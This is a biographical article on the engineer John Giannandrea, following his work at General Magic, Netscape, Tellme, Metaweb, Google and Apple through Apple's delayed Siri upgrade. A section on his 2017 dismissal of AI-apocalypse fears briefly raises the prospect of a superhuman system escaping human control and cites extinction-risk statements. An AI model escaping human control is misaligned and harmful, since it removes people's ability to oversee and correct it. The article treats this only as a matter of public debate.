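# John Giannandrea: a career from General Magic and Metaweb to Google and Apple

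## From Strathclyde to Metaweb: the early career, to 2010

John Giannandrea is a Scottish-born software engineer who led machine learning (software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) and then Search at Google. He ran artificial intelligence at Apple from 2018 until the company cut back his role in 2025. Few people have held the top AI post at two companies of that size, and his time at Apple ended in a dispute over why it had fallen behind its rivals. Before Google he spent most of two decades at Californian start-ups, working on handheld computers, web browsers, telephone speech recognition and a public database of facts.

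Giannandrea comes from Bridge of Allan, a small town near Stirling, and took an honours degree in computer science at the University of Strathclyde in 1988. The SETI Institute's *John Giannandrea*, a short biography from his years at Apple, lists both that degree and the honorary doctorate that Strathclyde gave him in 2013. *Meet Google's artificial intelligence chief*, a Fortune profile by Rao (2015), reports that he often cited the computer in *Star Trek*, which could answer spoken questions intelligently, as a motivation for his early projects. This 2015 account is retrospective, and it fits some of his jobs better than others.

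### General Magic, 1992 to 1994

Giannandrea joined General Magic in 1992 as a senior engineer. Marc Porat had started the project inside Apple in 1989, and in May 1990 he spun it out as a separate company with Andy Hertzfeld and Bill Atkinson, who had written much of the Macintosh's key software. Well over a decade before the iPhone, they wanted to build a pocket communicator with a touchscreen that would send messages, keep appointments and buy things on its owner's behalf. General Magic wrote the operating system, Magic Cap, and a programming language for network services, Telescript, and left the hardware to partners such as Sony and Motorola.

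Rao describes what Giannandrea worked on there as an early personal assistant. The SETI Institute biography mentions "peripatetic programming", the central idea of Telescript, in which a program moves from one computer to another while it is running. Jim White, who led the design of the language, explains the reasoning in *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996). Computers usually worked together through remote procedure calling, in which one machine sends a request and the other sends a reply. White objected that every step of a task required another exchange.

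White's example is a user who wants to delete every file on a server that is at least two months old. The user's computer requests the names and ages of the files, works out which ones are old enough, and then sends a separate request for each deletion. Deleting *n* files this way takes *n* + 1 requests and *n* + 1 replies, so twenty files require 42 messages. In his alternative, the user's computer sends the server a small program that contains the two-month rule. The program runs on the server and deletes the old files there, so one message is enough however many files there are. The saving mattered most on slow and expensive links, which in the early 1990s meant wireless networks and home telephone lines. A communicator could also send its program, disconnect, and reconnect later to collect the result.

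Telescript let a program move to another computer in the middle of its work. This was new, although computers had been downloading programs over networks for twenty years. White calls such a program an agent. It consisted of a procedure and its current state, meaning the data it had gathered and the point it had reached. To move, the agent executed an instruction named *go* with a "ticket" that specified the destination and terms such as a deadline. The Telescript software packed up the procedure and state, sent them across the network and unpacked them at the other end, where the agent continued from its next instruction. If the trip failed, the *go* instruction failed too, and the agent's code had to handle the error.

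Buying theatre tickets would have worked roughly like this. The user's communicator sends an agent to a "place" on a server, in this case a ticket office. There the agent executes a second instruction, *meet*, to contact the ticket seller's program, and the two programs call each other's procedures to find seats and settle the order. If the user wants to choose the seats, the agent connects to the communicator and sends the seating plan. After the purchase, the agent returns to the communicator with the details.

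White had planned for the security risk of running strangers' programs on a server. Each agent carried an "authority", the identity of the person or organisation it represented. The language did not allow an agent to hide or falsify its authority, and a server could reject an agent whose authority it could not verify. A "permit" limited which instructions the agent could execute and how much of the server's resources it could use.

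Sony (1994) launched the first product, the Magic Link, on 28 September 1994 as a 1.2-pound communicator for mobile professionals that came with AT&T's PersonaLink message service. It cost about $800 and few people bought it. The internet was already growing fast, but PersonaLink was a closed network that did not connect to it, so Rao is a little generous in writing that the product fizzled in the pre-internet era. Telescript was also hard to spread, because an agent could only visit a server whose owner had installed the Telescript software, and owners had little reason to install it while there were few agents to serve. White conceded in 1996 that the electronic marketplace he was describing did not yet exist, though he saw its beginnings in the internet. By then, a shop that wanted to sell online could put up a web page, which any browser could open. AT&T shut PersonaLink down in 1996,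 and General Magic's partners had stopped making the devices by 1997.

### Netscape, 1994 to 1999

Giannandrea had probably left General Magic before the Magic Link went on sale, since by his own account he spent the summer of 1994 at Netscape, which was about to make the web browser a mass product. He was employee No. 18. Jim Clark, the founder of the computer maker Silicon Graphics, had started the company that spring with Marc Andreessen, who had helped write Mosaic, an early graphical browser, as a student at the University of Illinois. They first named the company after Mosaic. *Netscape IPO 20-year anniversary* (Lashinsky, 2015), an oral history that Fortune had first compiled ten years earlier, includes Giannandrea's memories of that year.

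Giannandrea remembers that in about a week Clark hired nearly everyone who had ever worked on a web browser, most of whom were very young and none of whom had shipped a product. Clark then hired an equal number of experienced Silicon Graphics engineers, who had delivered complicated systems to large companies and defence contractors. The plan was to give the browser away and sell web server software, which did not exist yet. Spyglass and several other start-ups were pursuing the same market, so the engineers worked in a hurry. Andreessen spent his days in meetings and sent out lists of changes at three in the morning, and by the next morning people were working on them. Netscape went public on 9 August 1995 at $28 a share and closed that day at $58.

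Giannandrea was almost certainly not Netscape's chief technology officer (CTO), although Rao says he was. Lashinsky names Andreessen as the technology chief in 1994. Tech Monitor's *Netscape Puts Hahn in Charge of Technology* reports that Eric Hahn, who had come to Netscape when it bought his company Collabra, replaced Andreessen as CTO in October 1997. Hahn left in June 1998, and the Los Angeles Times' *Netscape’s Chief Technology Officer to Leave* (1998) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that nobody would succeed him.

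The confusion most likely comes from how Netscape then planned to fill Hahn's job. According to Tech Monitor, the company meant to split it among separate CTOs for each product division, although the Los Angeles Times reported that Netscape said only that it might name people to advisory roles in each group. Giannandrea held a divisional post of this kind. A ZDNet report from about 2000, which survives in Softpanorama's *Netscape 5 Saga*, describes him as chief technologist and principal engineer of the browser group. It credits him with a part in every release of Navigator from the first test version of 1.0 in 1994 to version 4.5 in October 1998. He was therefore the senior technical figure on Netscape's best-known product, but not the company's CTO.

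One of his projects there, "smart browsing", anticipated his later work. The Independent's *Key developers quit Netscape* describes him as a co-creator of the feature, which was part of Communicator, the software suite that included Navigator. Smart browsing let people type a plain name into the address bar instead of a web address, and it listed sites related to the page on the screen.

By the spring of 1999 the internet provider AOL had bought Netscape, which had lost much of its market to Microsoft. Rachel Chalmers reported that Jamie Zawinski, one of the browser's best-known engineers, resigned on 1 April. Giannandrea left the next day after five years. Zawinski published a long complaint that the company had grown big and stopped innovating, while Giannandrea left more quietly. Mike Shaver, who took over some of Zawinski's duties at Mozilla, the open-source project that grew out of Netscape's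 browser, credited both men with excellent work in getting Mozilla as far as it had come.

### Tellme Networks, 1999 to 2005

He went straight to another start-up, Tellme Networks, which was being set up by Mike McCue, a vice president of technology at Netscape, and Angus Davis, a product manager there. According to the ZDNet report, McCue and Davis founded the company and brought Giannandrea along, while the SETI Institute biography describes him as a co-founder with McCue. Either way, he was in the small team that assembled in April 1999, and he was Tellme's CTO until 2005.

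Tellme's idea was to give people information from the internet over an ordinary telephone. Callers dialled 1-800-555-TELL and asked for a local business, driving directions, a sports score, a share price, the weather or film times. The free number was largely an advertisement, and the business lay in running telephone services for other companies. Tellme built those services on VoiceXML, an open standard for writing telephone dialogues in much the way that HTML is a standard for writing web pages. Under that standard, a caller who wanted a share price would get it like this:

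1. Tellme's system answers the call and fetches a VoiceXML document from a web server, as a browser fetches a page.
2. The document contains a question, such as "Which company?", which the system plays to the caller. It also contains a grammar, a list of the words and phrases that can count as an answer at this point in the call.
3. A speech recogniser compares the sound of the caller's reply with the phrases in the grammar and picks the closest match, with a score for how good the match is. If the score is low, the system asks the caller to repeat or confirm.
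4. The system sends the matched phrase to the web server, just as if the caller had typed it into a form on a web page, and the server looks up the price in an ordinary database.
5. The server sends back a new document with the answer in it. The system reads this out in recorded or synthetic speech and waits for the next request.

Tellme's speech recognition depended mostly on the grammar. Recognisers of that time were poor at transcribing free speech over a telephone line, but they could often pick the right company or city out of a list. They could not handle requests outside the list. Tellme could lengthen and tune its lists, and it analysed callers' requests to make the system more accurate. But the software only matched sounds to phrases and had no representation of what a company or a city was. The facts were stored in a database built for each service.

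The service sold well within those limits. Tellme ran American Airlines' flight information line, took orders for Domino's pizzas, and handled directory assistance for AT&T and Verizon Wireless, according to domain-b's *Microsoft to acquire voice-search provider Tellme networks* (2007). The SETI Institute biography also lists FedEx and Merrill Lynch as customers. When Microsoft (2007) announced in March 2007 that it would buy Tellme, the company had more than 320 employees, and over 40 million people a month were using telephone services that ran on its platform.

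Microsoft announced on 14 March 2007 that it would acquire Tellme, but did not disclose the terms. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Acquire Tellme Networks* (2007) cited a news report that put the price at about $800 million, which the companies would not comment on, and an estimate of more than $1 billion from Jason Maynard, a Credit Suisse analyst. Klie (2007), in *Microsoft to Acquire Tellme Networks*, also treated the $800 million as a rumour, and noted that it would make the deal Microsoft's largest since 2002. Giannandrea had left Tellme about two years before the sale.

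### Metaweb and Freebase, 2005 to 2010

Rao explains the move by saying that Giannandrea had come to see word recognition as a small part of getting people and computers to understand each other. The next part was knowledge of the things words refer to. Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who had designed massively parallel machines in the 1980s, was approaching the same problem from a different direction. In 2000 he had written an essay, "Aristotle", that imagined a computer tutor drawing on a shared store of human knowledge. In *Addendum to Aristotle* (Hillis, 2007), he recalls deciding that the tutor and the store together were too much to attempt, and keeping only the store. The dot-com collapse made money scarce even for that. By the time investors were interested again, he had met Giannandrea, "a great engineer", and the product designer Veda Hlubinka-Cook, who both wanted to build the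 same thing.

The three founded Metaweb in San Francisco in July 2005, with Giannandrea as CTO. The company raised $15 million in March 2006 and another $42.5 million in January 2008. Its product, Freebase, was an open database that stored facts about people, places and things as links between entities. Metaweb announced it publicly in March 2007.

Wikipedia was already six years old by then, and Hillis explained why the world also needed Freebase. He argued that Wikipedia and the web hold knowledge in a form meant for people to read. The facts are mixed with the sentences and layout that present them, and computers in 2007 could not reliably extract them. Freebase would store the facts separately, and software would generate whatever presentation a particular reader needed.

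*A Platform for Scalable, Collaborative, Structured Information Integration* (Bollacker, Tufts and colleagues, 2007), a paper by four members of the Metaweb team, describes the scheme for storing them. The scheme's basic unit is the entity, which the paper calls a "topic". An entity can be a concrete thing, such as Bill Clinton or the city of Vancouver, or an abstraction, such as the number pi. Each entity has exactly one globally unique identifier, however many names people use for it.

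Entities belong to types, such as Person, Airport or Film Actor. An entity can have several types and can gain or lose them over time. A person who wins an American presidential election, for example, gains the type US President. Each type has a set of properties, called its schema, which for Person includes date of birth. Some properties hold a plain value, such as a date, number or piece of text, while others link to another entity. Every property also has an "expected type", which indicates what a link is likely to lead to, such as a location for place of birth.

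Metaweb made Freebase's types independent of one another instead of arranging them in a hierarchy. A more traditional design would have made Film Actor a branch of Person, with all of a person's properties. Metaweb kept the two separate because some film actors are dogs or robots, which have film credits and awards just as human actors do.

A small example shows what the links were for. Suppose that Freebase holds these four facts:

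| Entity | Property | Linked entity |
|---|---|---|
| *Local Hero* | directed by | Bill Forsyth |
| Bill Forsyth | place of birth | Glasgow |
| *Whisky Galore!* | directed by | Alexander Mackendrick |
| Alexander Mackendrick | place of birth | Boston, Massachusetts |

Suppose someone searches for films whose director was born in Glasgow. A search engine that only matches keywords looks for pages containing "film", "director", "born" and "Glasgow", without accounting for how those words are related. It can miss *Local Hero*, whose director was born in Glasgow, because a page about the film may never mention the city. It can also wrongly return a page about Mackendrick, who grew up and went to art school in Glasgow but was not born there, because that page is likely to contain all four words.

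In Freebase the same question is a template with blanks in it. The query language, MQL, was Metaweb's own, and a query would look something like this, with "null" marking each blank:

```
[{
  "type": "/film/film",
  "name": null,
  "directed_by": [{
    "name": null,
    "/people/person/place_of_birth": "Glasgow"
  }]
}]
```

The database looks for a film linked to a director who is linked to Glasgow, and it returns the same template with the blanks filled in with *Local Hero* and Bill Forsyth. *Whisky Galore!* is excluded because its director is linked to Boston. The query joins two separate facts, that Forsyth directed the film and that he is linked to Glasgow, so nobody had to record that *Local Hero* is a film by a Glaswegian. Different contributors could have entered the two facts without knowing of each other.

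A query can only join the two facts if both contributors attached them to the same identifier for Bill Forsyth. If Freebase held two entries for him, one with the film and one with the birthplace, the query would find nothing. Different places can also share a name. There are Glasgows in Kentucky and Montana, so a careful user would put the Scottish city's identifier into the query instead of its name. Metaweb tried to prevent duplicates by suggesting existing entities of the expected type as a contributor typed. Somebody recording which conditions dandelion treats, for example, was offered the existing entry for dyspepsia. If duplicates got through, any user could mark two entries as the same thing, and a person or a program would merge them later.

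The other difficulty with letting the public write a database is that people disagree about facts and how to classify them. Metaweb accommodated this by letting any user create types and properties, even ones that contradicted each other. Since Freebase recorded who had contributed each statement, readers could filter out contributors they did not trust. In the conference talk *Freebase*, Giannandrea (2008) presented this "consensus schema-building" as an alternative to designing complex ontologies, the formal systems of categories that specialists draw up in advance. Freebase could grow quickly because nobody had to settle the categories first, but programs using the data could not rely on it being consistent. Bollacker, Tufts and colleagues acknowledged putting collaboration ahead of logical consistency.

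Metaweb's database grew quickly. The company loaded it with material from large open collections such as Wikipedia and the music catalogue MusicBrainz, and let anyone reuse the result under a Creative Commons licence. In April 2007, when the service was still in early testing, Bollacker, Cook and Tufts (2007), in *Freebase*, counted millions of entities and tens of millions of relationships between them. By mid-2008 the database held more than 125 million tuples (single stored statements, like the rows of the table above), more than 4,000 types and more than 7,000 properties, according to Bollacker, Paritosh and colleagues (2008), in *Freebase*. That averages fewer than two properties per type, which suggests that many of the types were little more than labels. Google bought Metaweb in July 2010, and Giannandrea went with it to work on what became the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of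 entities and the relations between them.

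## Google: the Knowledge Graph, machine learning, Search and his views on AI risk

Google announced on 16 July 2010 that it had bought Metaweb. It did not disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press' *Google buys Metaweb to 'improve search'* (2010). At the time, Google could answer a few factual questions at the top of its results page, such as when Barack Obama's birthday is. In a blog post, Jack Menzel, a director of product management, gave examples of questions that were still too hard. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) quoted two of them: colleges on the west coast with tuition under $30,000, and actors over 40 who have won at least one Oscar.

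Answering these questions, like finding films whose director was born in Glasgow, requires combining facts that may never appear together on one web page. Freebase could already run such queries on its 12 million entities.

### The Knowledge Graph and the end of Freebase, 2010 to 2016

Giannandrea founded the team that built the Knowledge Graph, according to the SETI Institute biography. The team started from Freebase and enlarged it. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Amit Singhal, who ran Google's search engine, wrote in 2012 that the database had grown from 12 million entities and attributes to more than 200 million since Google bought Metaweb. Google launched the Knowledge Graph that May, at first for English-language users in the United States. It held more than 500 million objects and 3.5 billion facts about them. Google's *Introducing the Knowledge Graph* names Freebase, Wikipedia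 and the CIA World Factbook among its public sources, and says Google had extended these on a much larger scale.

A keyword engine treats a search for "Taj Mahal" as two words, whereas the Knowledge Graph has separate entries for the monument, the musician and a casino in Atlantic City. Google could therefore ask users which one they meant and narrow the results to it. It then showed a short panel of facts about that entity. Google chose these facts by counting what people had asked in the past. Users wanted to know which books Charles Dickens wrote, but they asked about Frank Lloyd Wright's buildings more than his books. The panel for Tom Cruise answered 37 per cent of the next queries people typed about him.

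Most of these features dealt with one entity at a time. That is easier than answering Menzel's question about actors, which requires combining facts about thousands of people.

Google had promised in 2010 to maintain Freebase as a free and open database, and did so for less than five years. Douglas (2014), writing in *Announcement* for the Knowledge Graph team that Giannandrea had founded, told Freebase's users on 16 December that Google would close the service in mid-2015. He recommended Wikidata, a similar database that the Wikimedia Foundation had launched about two years earlier. He argued that it was growing fast, had an active community and was better suited to lead an open project.

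Google offered Freebase's contents to Wikidata, but Wikidata's guidelines called for a source for each fact. Many of Freebase's facts came from Wikipedia and cited only Wikipedia, not the original book or article. Google therefore proposed a tool for volunteers to match each fact to a possible source before adding it. Spencer Kelly, a Freebase user whose company had done a lot of this kind of checking by hand, replied that a fast worker could make about 3,000 judgements in an afternoon. At that rate, checking all of Freebase would take 898,000 afternoons. He wanted Wikidata to trust Freebase as a source, at least for common-sense facts. Denny Vrandečić, who had helped found Wikidata, answered that its community would have to decide, and that the tool looked like the most promising way to get the data in. Two years later, *From Freebase to Wikidata* (Pellissier Tanon, Vrandečić and colleagues,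 2016) still described the transfer as under way.

Some users thought Google had neglected Freebase well before it announced the closure. Johannes Athmer, a contributor since 2007, complained that important import tools had stopped working when Google moved the service to its own servers, and that the promised replacements never came. Google offered developers a new interface to the Knowledge Graph, but Douglas confirmed that it would not support deep queries, such as a search for films by directors born in Glasgow. Users who needed such queries had to wait for Wikidata's query service, which was still in development.

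Freebase had grown to 2.4 billion facts about 44 million subjects by the time Google shut down its query interface in 2016, about a year later than planned. UMBC tried Google's new interface and concluded that the Knowledge Graph still had Freebase data at its core. The final copies of the database are still free to download, but Google no longer maintains them.

### Head of machine learning

By 2015 Giannandrea was a vice president of engineering and Google's head of machine learning. He oversaw its computer science research and machine intelligence groups, whose teams worked on machine learning, computer perception, language understanding and quantum computing. Much of his job was to spread machine learning through the rest of the company. In October 2015 Rao reported that more than 100 teams were working with his group, up from a handful a year earlier. Machine-learning code had also become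 the largest user of computing power at Google.

Giannandrea's favourite demonstration was Google Photos, which could find every picture of a border collie in a user's collection. He described it to the journalist Steven Levy in 2016, in an article excerpted by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The software learns what the breed looks like from examples rather than a written description, and can then recognise puppies, old dogs and newly shorn dogs. The same technique works for thousands of other breeds, more than any person could identify. Giannandrea said that "for those narrow domains" people were seeing what some called superhuman performance. The limit to narrow domains mattered to him, and he relied on the same distinction when he talked about AI risk.

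Jeff Dean, a leader of Google's machine-learning work, told Levy that only a few thousand of the company's 25,000 engineers were proficient in machine learning. He wanted nearly all of them to be. In another extract, which Boing Boing (2016) published, Giannandrea expected engineers to need more mathematics and statistics and to spend less time "writing half a million lines of code". He was also working on self-driving cars, which used machine learning to detect pedestrians. But he told Rao that the "holy grail" was software that could understand and summarise language.

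### Running Search, 2016 to 2018

On 3 February 2016 Google named Giannandrea to succeed Singhal, who was retiring after 15 years. Google also folded its research division into Search, according to Engadget's *Google's new head of search is an AI research leader* (2016). In *Google puts AI expert in charge of its search algorithms*, Waters (2016) called the appointment a "sea change", because ranking was the core of Google's business and engineers had always written the ranking rules by hand.

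Google already used machine learning in ranking. Waters lists RankBrain among the projects Giannandrea had been in charge of. It was the first deep learning system in Search, meaning that it used a neural network with many layers of simple units whose connections adjust during training. *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines* (Clark, 2015) explains that RankBrain converts words and phrases into vectors, or lists of numbers, which are similar for phrases with similar meanings. When a user types an unfamiliar phrase, the system looks for known phrases with a similar meaning and filters the results accordingly.

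This helped most with the 15 per cent of each day's queries that were new to Google, such as "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain?" A program that matches keywords may take "consumer" to mean a shopper. RankBrain had learned from other pages that food chains involve animals, so Google could return pages about apex predators.

About five engineers began the RankBrain project, which took a year. Within months of its release, RankBrain had become the third most important of the hundreds of signals that determined a page's position in search results, according to Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google. In one test, Google's search engineers looked at pages and guessed which ones Google would rank highest. They were right 70 per cent of the time and RankBrain 80 per cent. The test showed that RankBrain could predict Google's own rankings, but not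 that users preferred its results. Corrado had better evidence from experiments in which Google switched RankBrain off. He said that switching it off would harm users as much as failing to serve half the pages on Wikipedia, but he gave no figures.

WIRED's *AI Is Transforming Google Search. The Rest of the Web Is Next* (2016) presented the change of leader as a victory for machine learning over hand-written rules. Edmond Lau, a former member of the search team, had written that Singhal had a philosophical bias against machine learning in ranking. Engineers could find out why hand-written rules ranked one page above another and adjust the weight of a particular signal. Both tasks were much harder with a neural network, which engineers had to retrain by trial and error. This also mattered outside Google because European antitrust investigators were asking whether the company had unfairly demoted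 its competitors' pages. Giannandrea stressed the benefits, telling reporters in the autumn of 2015 that "by building learning systems, we don't have to write these rules anymore." He thought such systems would scale better.

The contrast between the two men is somewhat overdrawn, since Singhal approved RankBrain for all of Google Search in early 2015. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who had covered search engines for nearly 20 years, expected gradual change. He noted in MarTech's *What's Next, As Google's Head Of Search Leaves* that Google had given only two or three examples of what RankBrain did, and that these seemed to show it was better at interpreting queries than at judging which pages were best. He also thought judging pages would be harder to automate than recognising cats, because people mostly agree on what a cat is but often disagree on which page is best.

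Sullivan's forecast was largely right. According to Google's *How AI powers great search results*, hundreds of older algorithms still run alongside the learned ones. In 2018 Google added neural matching, which compares the concepts in a whole query with those in a page. In 2019 it added BERT, a language model that takes account of how words combine, which came to play a part in almost every English query. Giannandrea had stepped down in April 2018, shortly before Apple hired him, and Google separated Search and AI again. Ben Gomes took over Search and Dean took over AI, according to BusinessTech's *Google announces management shake up* (2018).

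### His case against alarm

While he ran both Search and AI, Giannandrea became one of the better-known critics of warnings about superhuman AI. A public quarrel between Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had put the subject in the news in 2017. Musk wanted governments to regulate AI. Zuckerberg called his warnings "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

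Giannandrea joined the debate about AI risk on 19 September 2017, in an interview with Frederic Lardinois at TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference in San Francisco. "I'm definitely not worried about the AI apocalypse," he said (Huddleston, 2017, *Google's AI Chief Is 'Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse'*). He did not name Musk, but insideHPC's *Making Computers Smarter with Google's AI chief John Giannandrea* and other reports took Musk to be his target.

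His main reason was that computers were still so limited. In 2015 he had told Rao that a computer was "like a 4-year-old child", but when the comparison came up at Disrupt, he said that AI systems were "not nearly as general purpose as a 4-year-old child". A child can talk, recognise a dog and find the way to the kitchen, but a system that outperformed people at one of these tasks could not do the others.

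He therefore thought it was unreasonable to worry that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual tasks that people can do, would arrive soon. "I just see no evidence that we're on the cusp of this," he said, in excerpts Peters transcribed in *Meet Apple's new SVP for ML and AI (video)*. He did expect machine learning to transform many industries, through "practical and applied progress" on tools such as Google's search engine. His aim came from Doug Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and held that technology should augment the human intellect, not replace it. This is a good principle for a designer, but other designers may not follow it.

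Giannandrea also thought the warnings did harm. He called talk of a superhuman intelligence and the ethical problems it would bring "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible" because people who did not understand the technology became very concerned and overlooked its benefits. Manning gives this reason in *Google's A.I. Chief Claps Back at Elon Musk's A.I. Doomsday Predictions*, but shorter reports left it out. She also reports that he conceded that powerful technologies have unintended consequences and that people can use them for good or evil.

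Giannandrea did worry about biased training data. "The real safety question, if you want to call it that," he said, was that systems trained on biased data would be biased. MIT Technology Review's *Forget Killer Robots—Bias Is the Real AI Danger* reported the remark, which he made before a Google conference on people and AI that autumn. A machine-learning system learns patterns from its examples whether or not they are fair, so one trained on past decisions that treated a group worse is likely to do the same. Giannandrea wanted developers to be open about their training data and to search it for hidden biases. He said he would not trust a medical system if the seller could not explain how it worked or what data had gone into it.

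Bias was already a practical problem. Some American judges were using COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, to help make parole decisions. Its maker kept the workings secret, and the news organisation ProPublica found evidence that it might be biased against minorities. Disclosing the code and data would not always be enough to reveal bias, because the most powerful machine-learning methods were hard to interpret even for people who had both. Lau had described the same difficulty in Search, where Giannandrea had accepted it in return for better results. Google was also selling machine learning through its cloud service to other businesses, many of which had little expertise in finding bias.

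### The reply from Musk and others

Musk had called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" earlier that summer. Stephen Hawking, the physicist, had told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". On 4 September 2017, Musk wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. Such a war would not require AGI, because governments could fight over an advantage in much narrower systems. Giannandrea's remarks about superhuman intelligence did not address this risk.

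Giannandrea and Musk disagreed about how close AGI was. Giannandrea, who ran one of the world's largest AI research groups, reasoned from the systems he worked with and told MIT Technology Review that he saw "no technological basis as to why this is imminent at all". He did not argue that AGI was impossible or that it would be safe. His judgement was informed, but the case for preparing early does not depend on AGI being close. If a superhuman system could escape human control, and researchers and governments need many years to learn how to prevent that, they have to start before anyone can show that such a system is near.

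Giannandrea and Musk also disagreed about whether early warnings about AI do harm. Giannandrea thought they frightened the public for no good reason, while Musk thought waiting was the greater risk. Neither had much evidence. Giannandrea did not point to any useful project that the warnings had stopped, and Google's investment in AI was growing quickly. Musk was asking for regulation of systems that nobody yet knew how to build, so it was hard to say what the rules should be.

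AI has advanced faster since 2017 than Giannandrea expected. The systems he described could each do one narrow task. By late 2026 a single large language model, a machine-learning model trained on large amounts of text, can write software, discuss almost any subject and prove new mathematical theorems, so a four-year-old is no longer a useful comparison. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design that made these models possible, in June 2017, three months before he spoke at Disrupt. Few people foresaw how far it would go, and Giannandrea reportedly still had doubts about chatbots at Apple. Fast Company Middle East found in 2026 that even the technologists most responsible for AI's progress disagreed widely about when AGI might arrive.

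Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is still unsettled. Rapid progress has removed Giannandrea's main reason for not worrying, but it does not prove that Musk and Hawking were right about extinction. Google's own AI leaders now discuss the possibility openly. Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to that of nuclear war. When Fortune (2026) asked her in August how likely she thought extinction was, she answered, "It's not zero." Musk, meanwhile, was describing a future in which AI had made money irrelevant by 2036.

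## Apple: what he ran, what he lost and how he left, 2018 to 2026

On 3 April 2018, just after Google had confirmed Giannandrea's replacements, The New York Times broke the news that he was moving to Apple, as Meyer (2018) recounted in *Apple Just Poached Google’s AI Chief. Now Maybe Siri Will Get Smarter*. Apple confirmed that he would run its machine learning and AI strategy and report directly to Tim Cook, the chief executive. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was the product that most obviously needed his expertise. Apple had launched it in 2011, years before Amazon and Google had their own assistants, but by 2018 reviewers usually ranked it behind both.

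### Siri and Core ML under one head

At first Giannandrea ran strategy but not Siri, which belonged to Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief. That changed on 10 July 2018, when Apple confirmed that it was putting its Siri and Core ML teams into a single AI and machine learning group under Giannandrea. Daring Fireball's *Apple Combines Machine Learning and Siri Teams Under John Giannandrea* (2018) quotes TechCrunch's report of the change.

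Core ML is Apple's software for running machine-learning models inside apps. A developer trains a model elsewhere, converts it to Apple's format and puts it in an app. When the app needs a prediction, such as the breed of a dog in a photograph, Core ML runs the model on the phone's own chips, so the photograph does not have to leave the phone. Apple released Core ML in 2017, before Giannandrea arrived. Two months after he joined, Apple released Create ML, a companion tool that lets developers train simple models on a Mac.

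The reorganisation put both teams under Giannandrea, but they kept their internal structures and continued to contribute to mapping, developer tools and other projects, VentureBeat reported. Giannandrea kept his title, which SiliconANGLE's *Apple combines its Siri and AI teams under former Googler John Giannandrea* (2018) gives as chief of machine learning and AI strategy. Federighi remained in charge of the operating systems that Siri ran on.

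On 20 December 2018, Apple promoted Giannandrea to senior vice president of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Strategy and put him on its executive team (Apple, 2018). He was responsible for AI strategy across all the company's products and services, and for the development of Core ML and Siri. Cook said Giannandrea had "hit the ground running".

Apple never announced its self-driving car project, but in December 2020 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had moved the unit under Giannandrea. By late 2021 Kevin Lynch, who ran the Apple Watch software, was leading the project. Apple cancelled it in February 2024, and Bloomberg reported that many of its staff would move to Giannandrea's division to work on generative AI.

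### What Apple shipped before 2024

Giannandrea described his first months in a 2020 interview with Ars Technica. He liked drawing on an iPad with the Apple Pencil, and went looking for the machine-learning team that worked on handwriting. Apple had no such team, according to iMore's summary of the interview, *Apple believes it is the leader in machine learning, even over Google*. He said things had changed dramatically since. That autumn Apple released Scribble, which turns handwriting into typed text in any text box on an iPad.

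Most of what Apple shipped in those years was a small improvement to something people already used. Giannandrea's examples in 2020 included translation, offline dictation and an Apple Watch feature that detected hand-washing. He wanted the intelligence in such devices to "sort of disappear", as quoted in MacStories' *John Giannandrea on the Broad Reach of Machine Learning in Apple’s Products*. He also argued that running a model on the device, close to the data, was better than sending the data to a bigger model in a data centre.

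Siri improved in the same piecemeal way. In 2019 it got a voice generated entirely by a neural network. From 2021 newer iPhones could recognise speech without sending the recording to Apple, which made Siri faster and let it set a timer or open an app offline. In 2023 Apple added a small transformer language model to the iPhone keyboard to improve autocorrect. Apple seldom credits features to particular teams, so it is hard to say how much of the work outside Siri and Core ML came from Giannandrea's group and how much from Federighi's.

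None of this resembled ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that Apple had built a system called Ajax for creating large language models, as well as a chatbot for its own staff, and that Giannandrea and Federighi were leading the work. Apple did not announce a generative AI product until the summer of 2024.

### Apple Intelligence and the delayed Siri

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, on 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developers' conference. Some features rewrote text, summarised notifications or made pictures. The most ambitious was personalized Siri, which was to search a person's own messages, emails, photos and calendar for answers, take account of what was on the screen, and carry out tasks within and across apps.

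In the demonstration, an Apple manager asked Siri when her mother's flight would land. To answer, Siri had to identify her mother, find the email her mother had sent with the flight details, and check the flight number against live tracking data. The manager then asked about their lunch plans, which were in a text message, and how long it would take to get to the restaurant from the airport. She never named the flight, the restaurant or the airport. The older Siri could look up a flight if given its number, but could not search the user's email for it.

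Apple said these abilities would arrive over the following year. In the meantime it promoted the iPhone 16 for its Apple Intelligence features, although the phone went on sale in September 2024 without any of them. The first features came out on 28 October, and reviewers found them incremental, as Nusca (2025) noted in *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership*. In one television advertisement, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café a couple of months before, a question that no iPhone on sale could answer.

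On 7 March 2025 Apple postponed the personalized Siri upgrade. A spokeswoman, Jacqueline Roy, told the blogger John Gruber that it would take longer than the company had thought and that Apple expected to release it "in the coming year", which executives clarified in June meant 2026. Apple also withdrew the Ramsey advertisement. Buyers of the iPhone 16 brought a class action over the missing features. Apple settled the case for $250 million in December 2025, according to The Keyword, a technology news site.

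### The meeting in early 2025

Apple's senior executives probably met to discuss who should run AI before the company announced the delay. The public learned of the meeting more than a year later, when Mark Gurman of Bloomberg described it in his *Power On* newsletter on 7 June 2026. 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple’s AI shakeup* quotes part of his account. Other sites' versions appear to derive from the newsletter, so they do not corroborate it. Apple has not confirmed the account, and Gurman did not name his sources.

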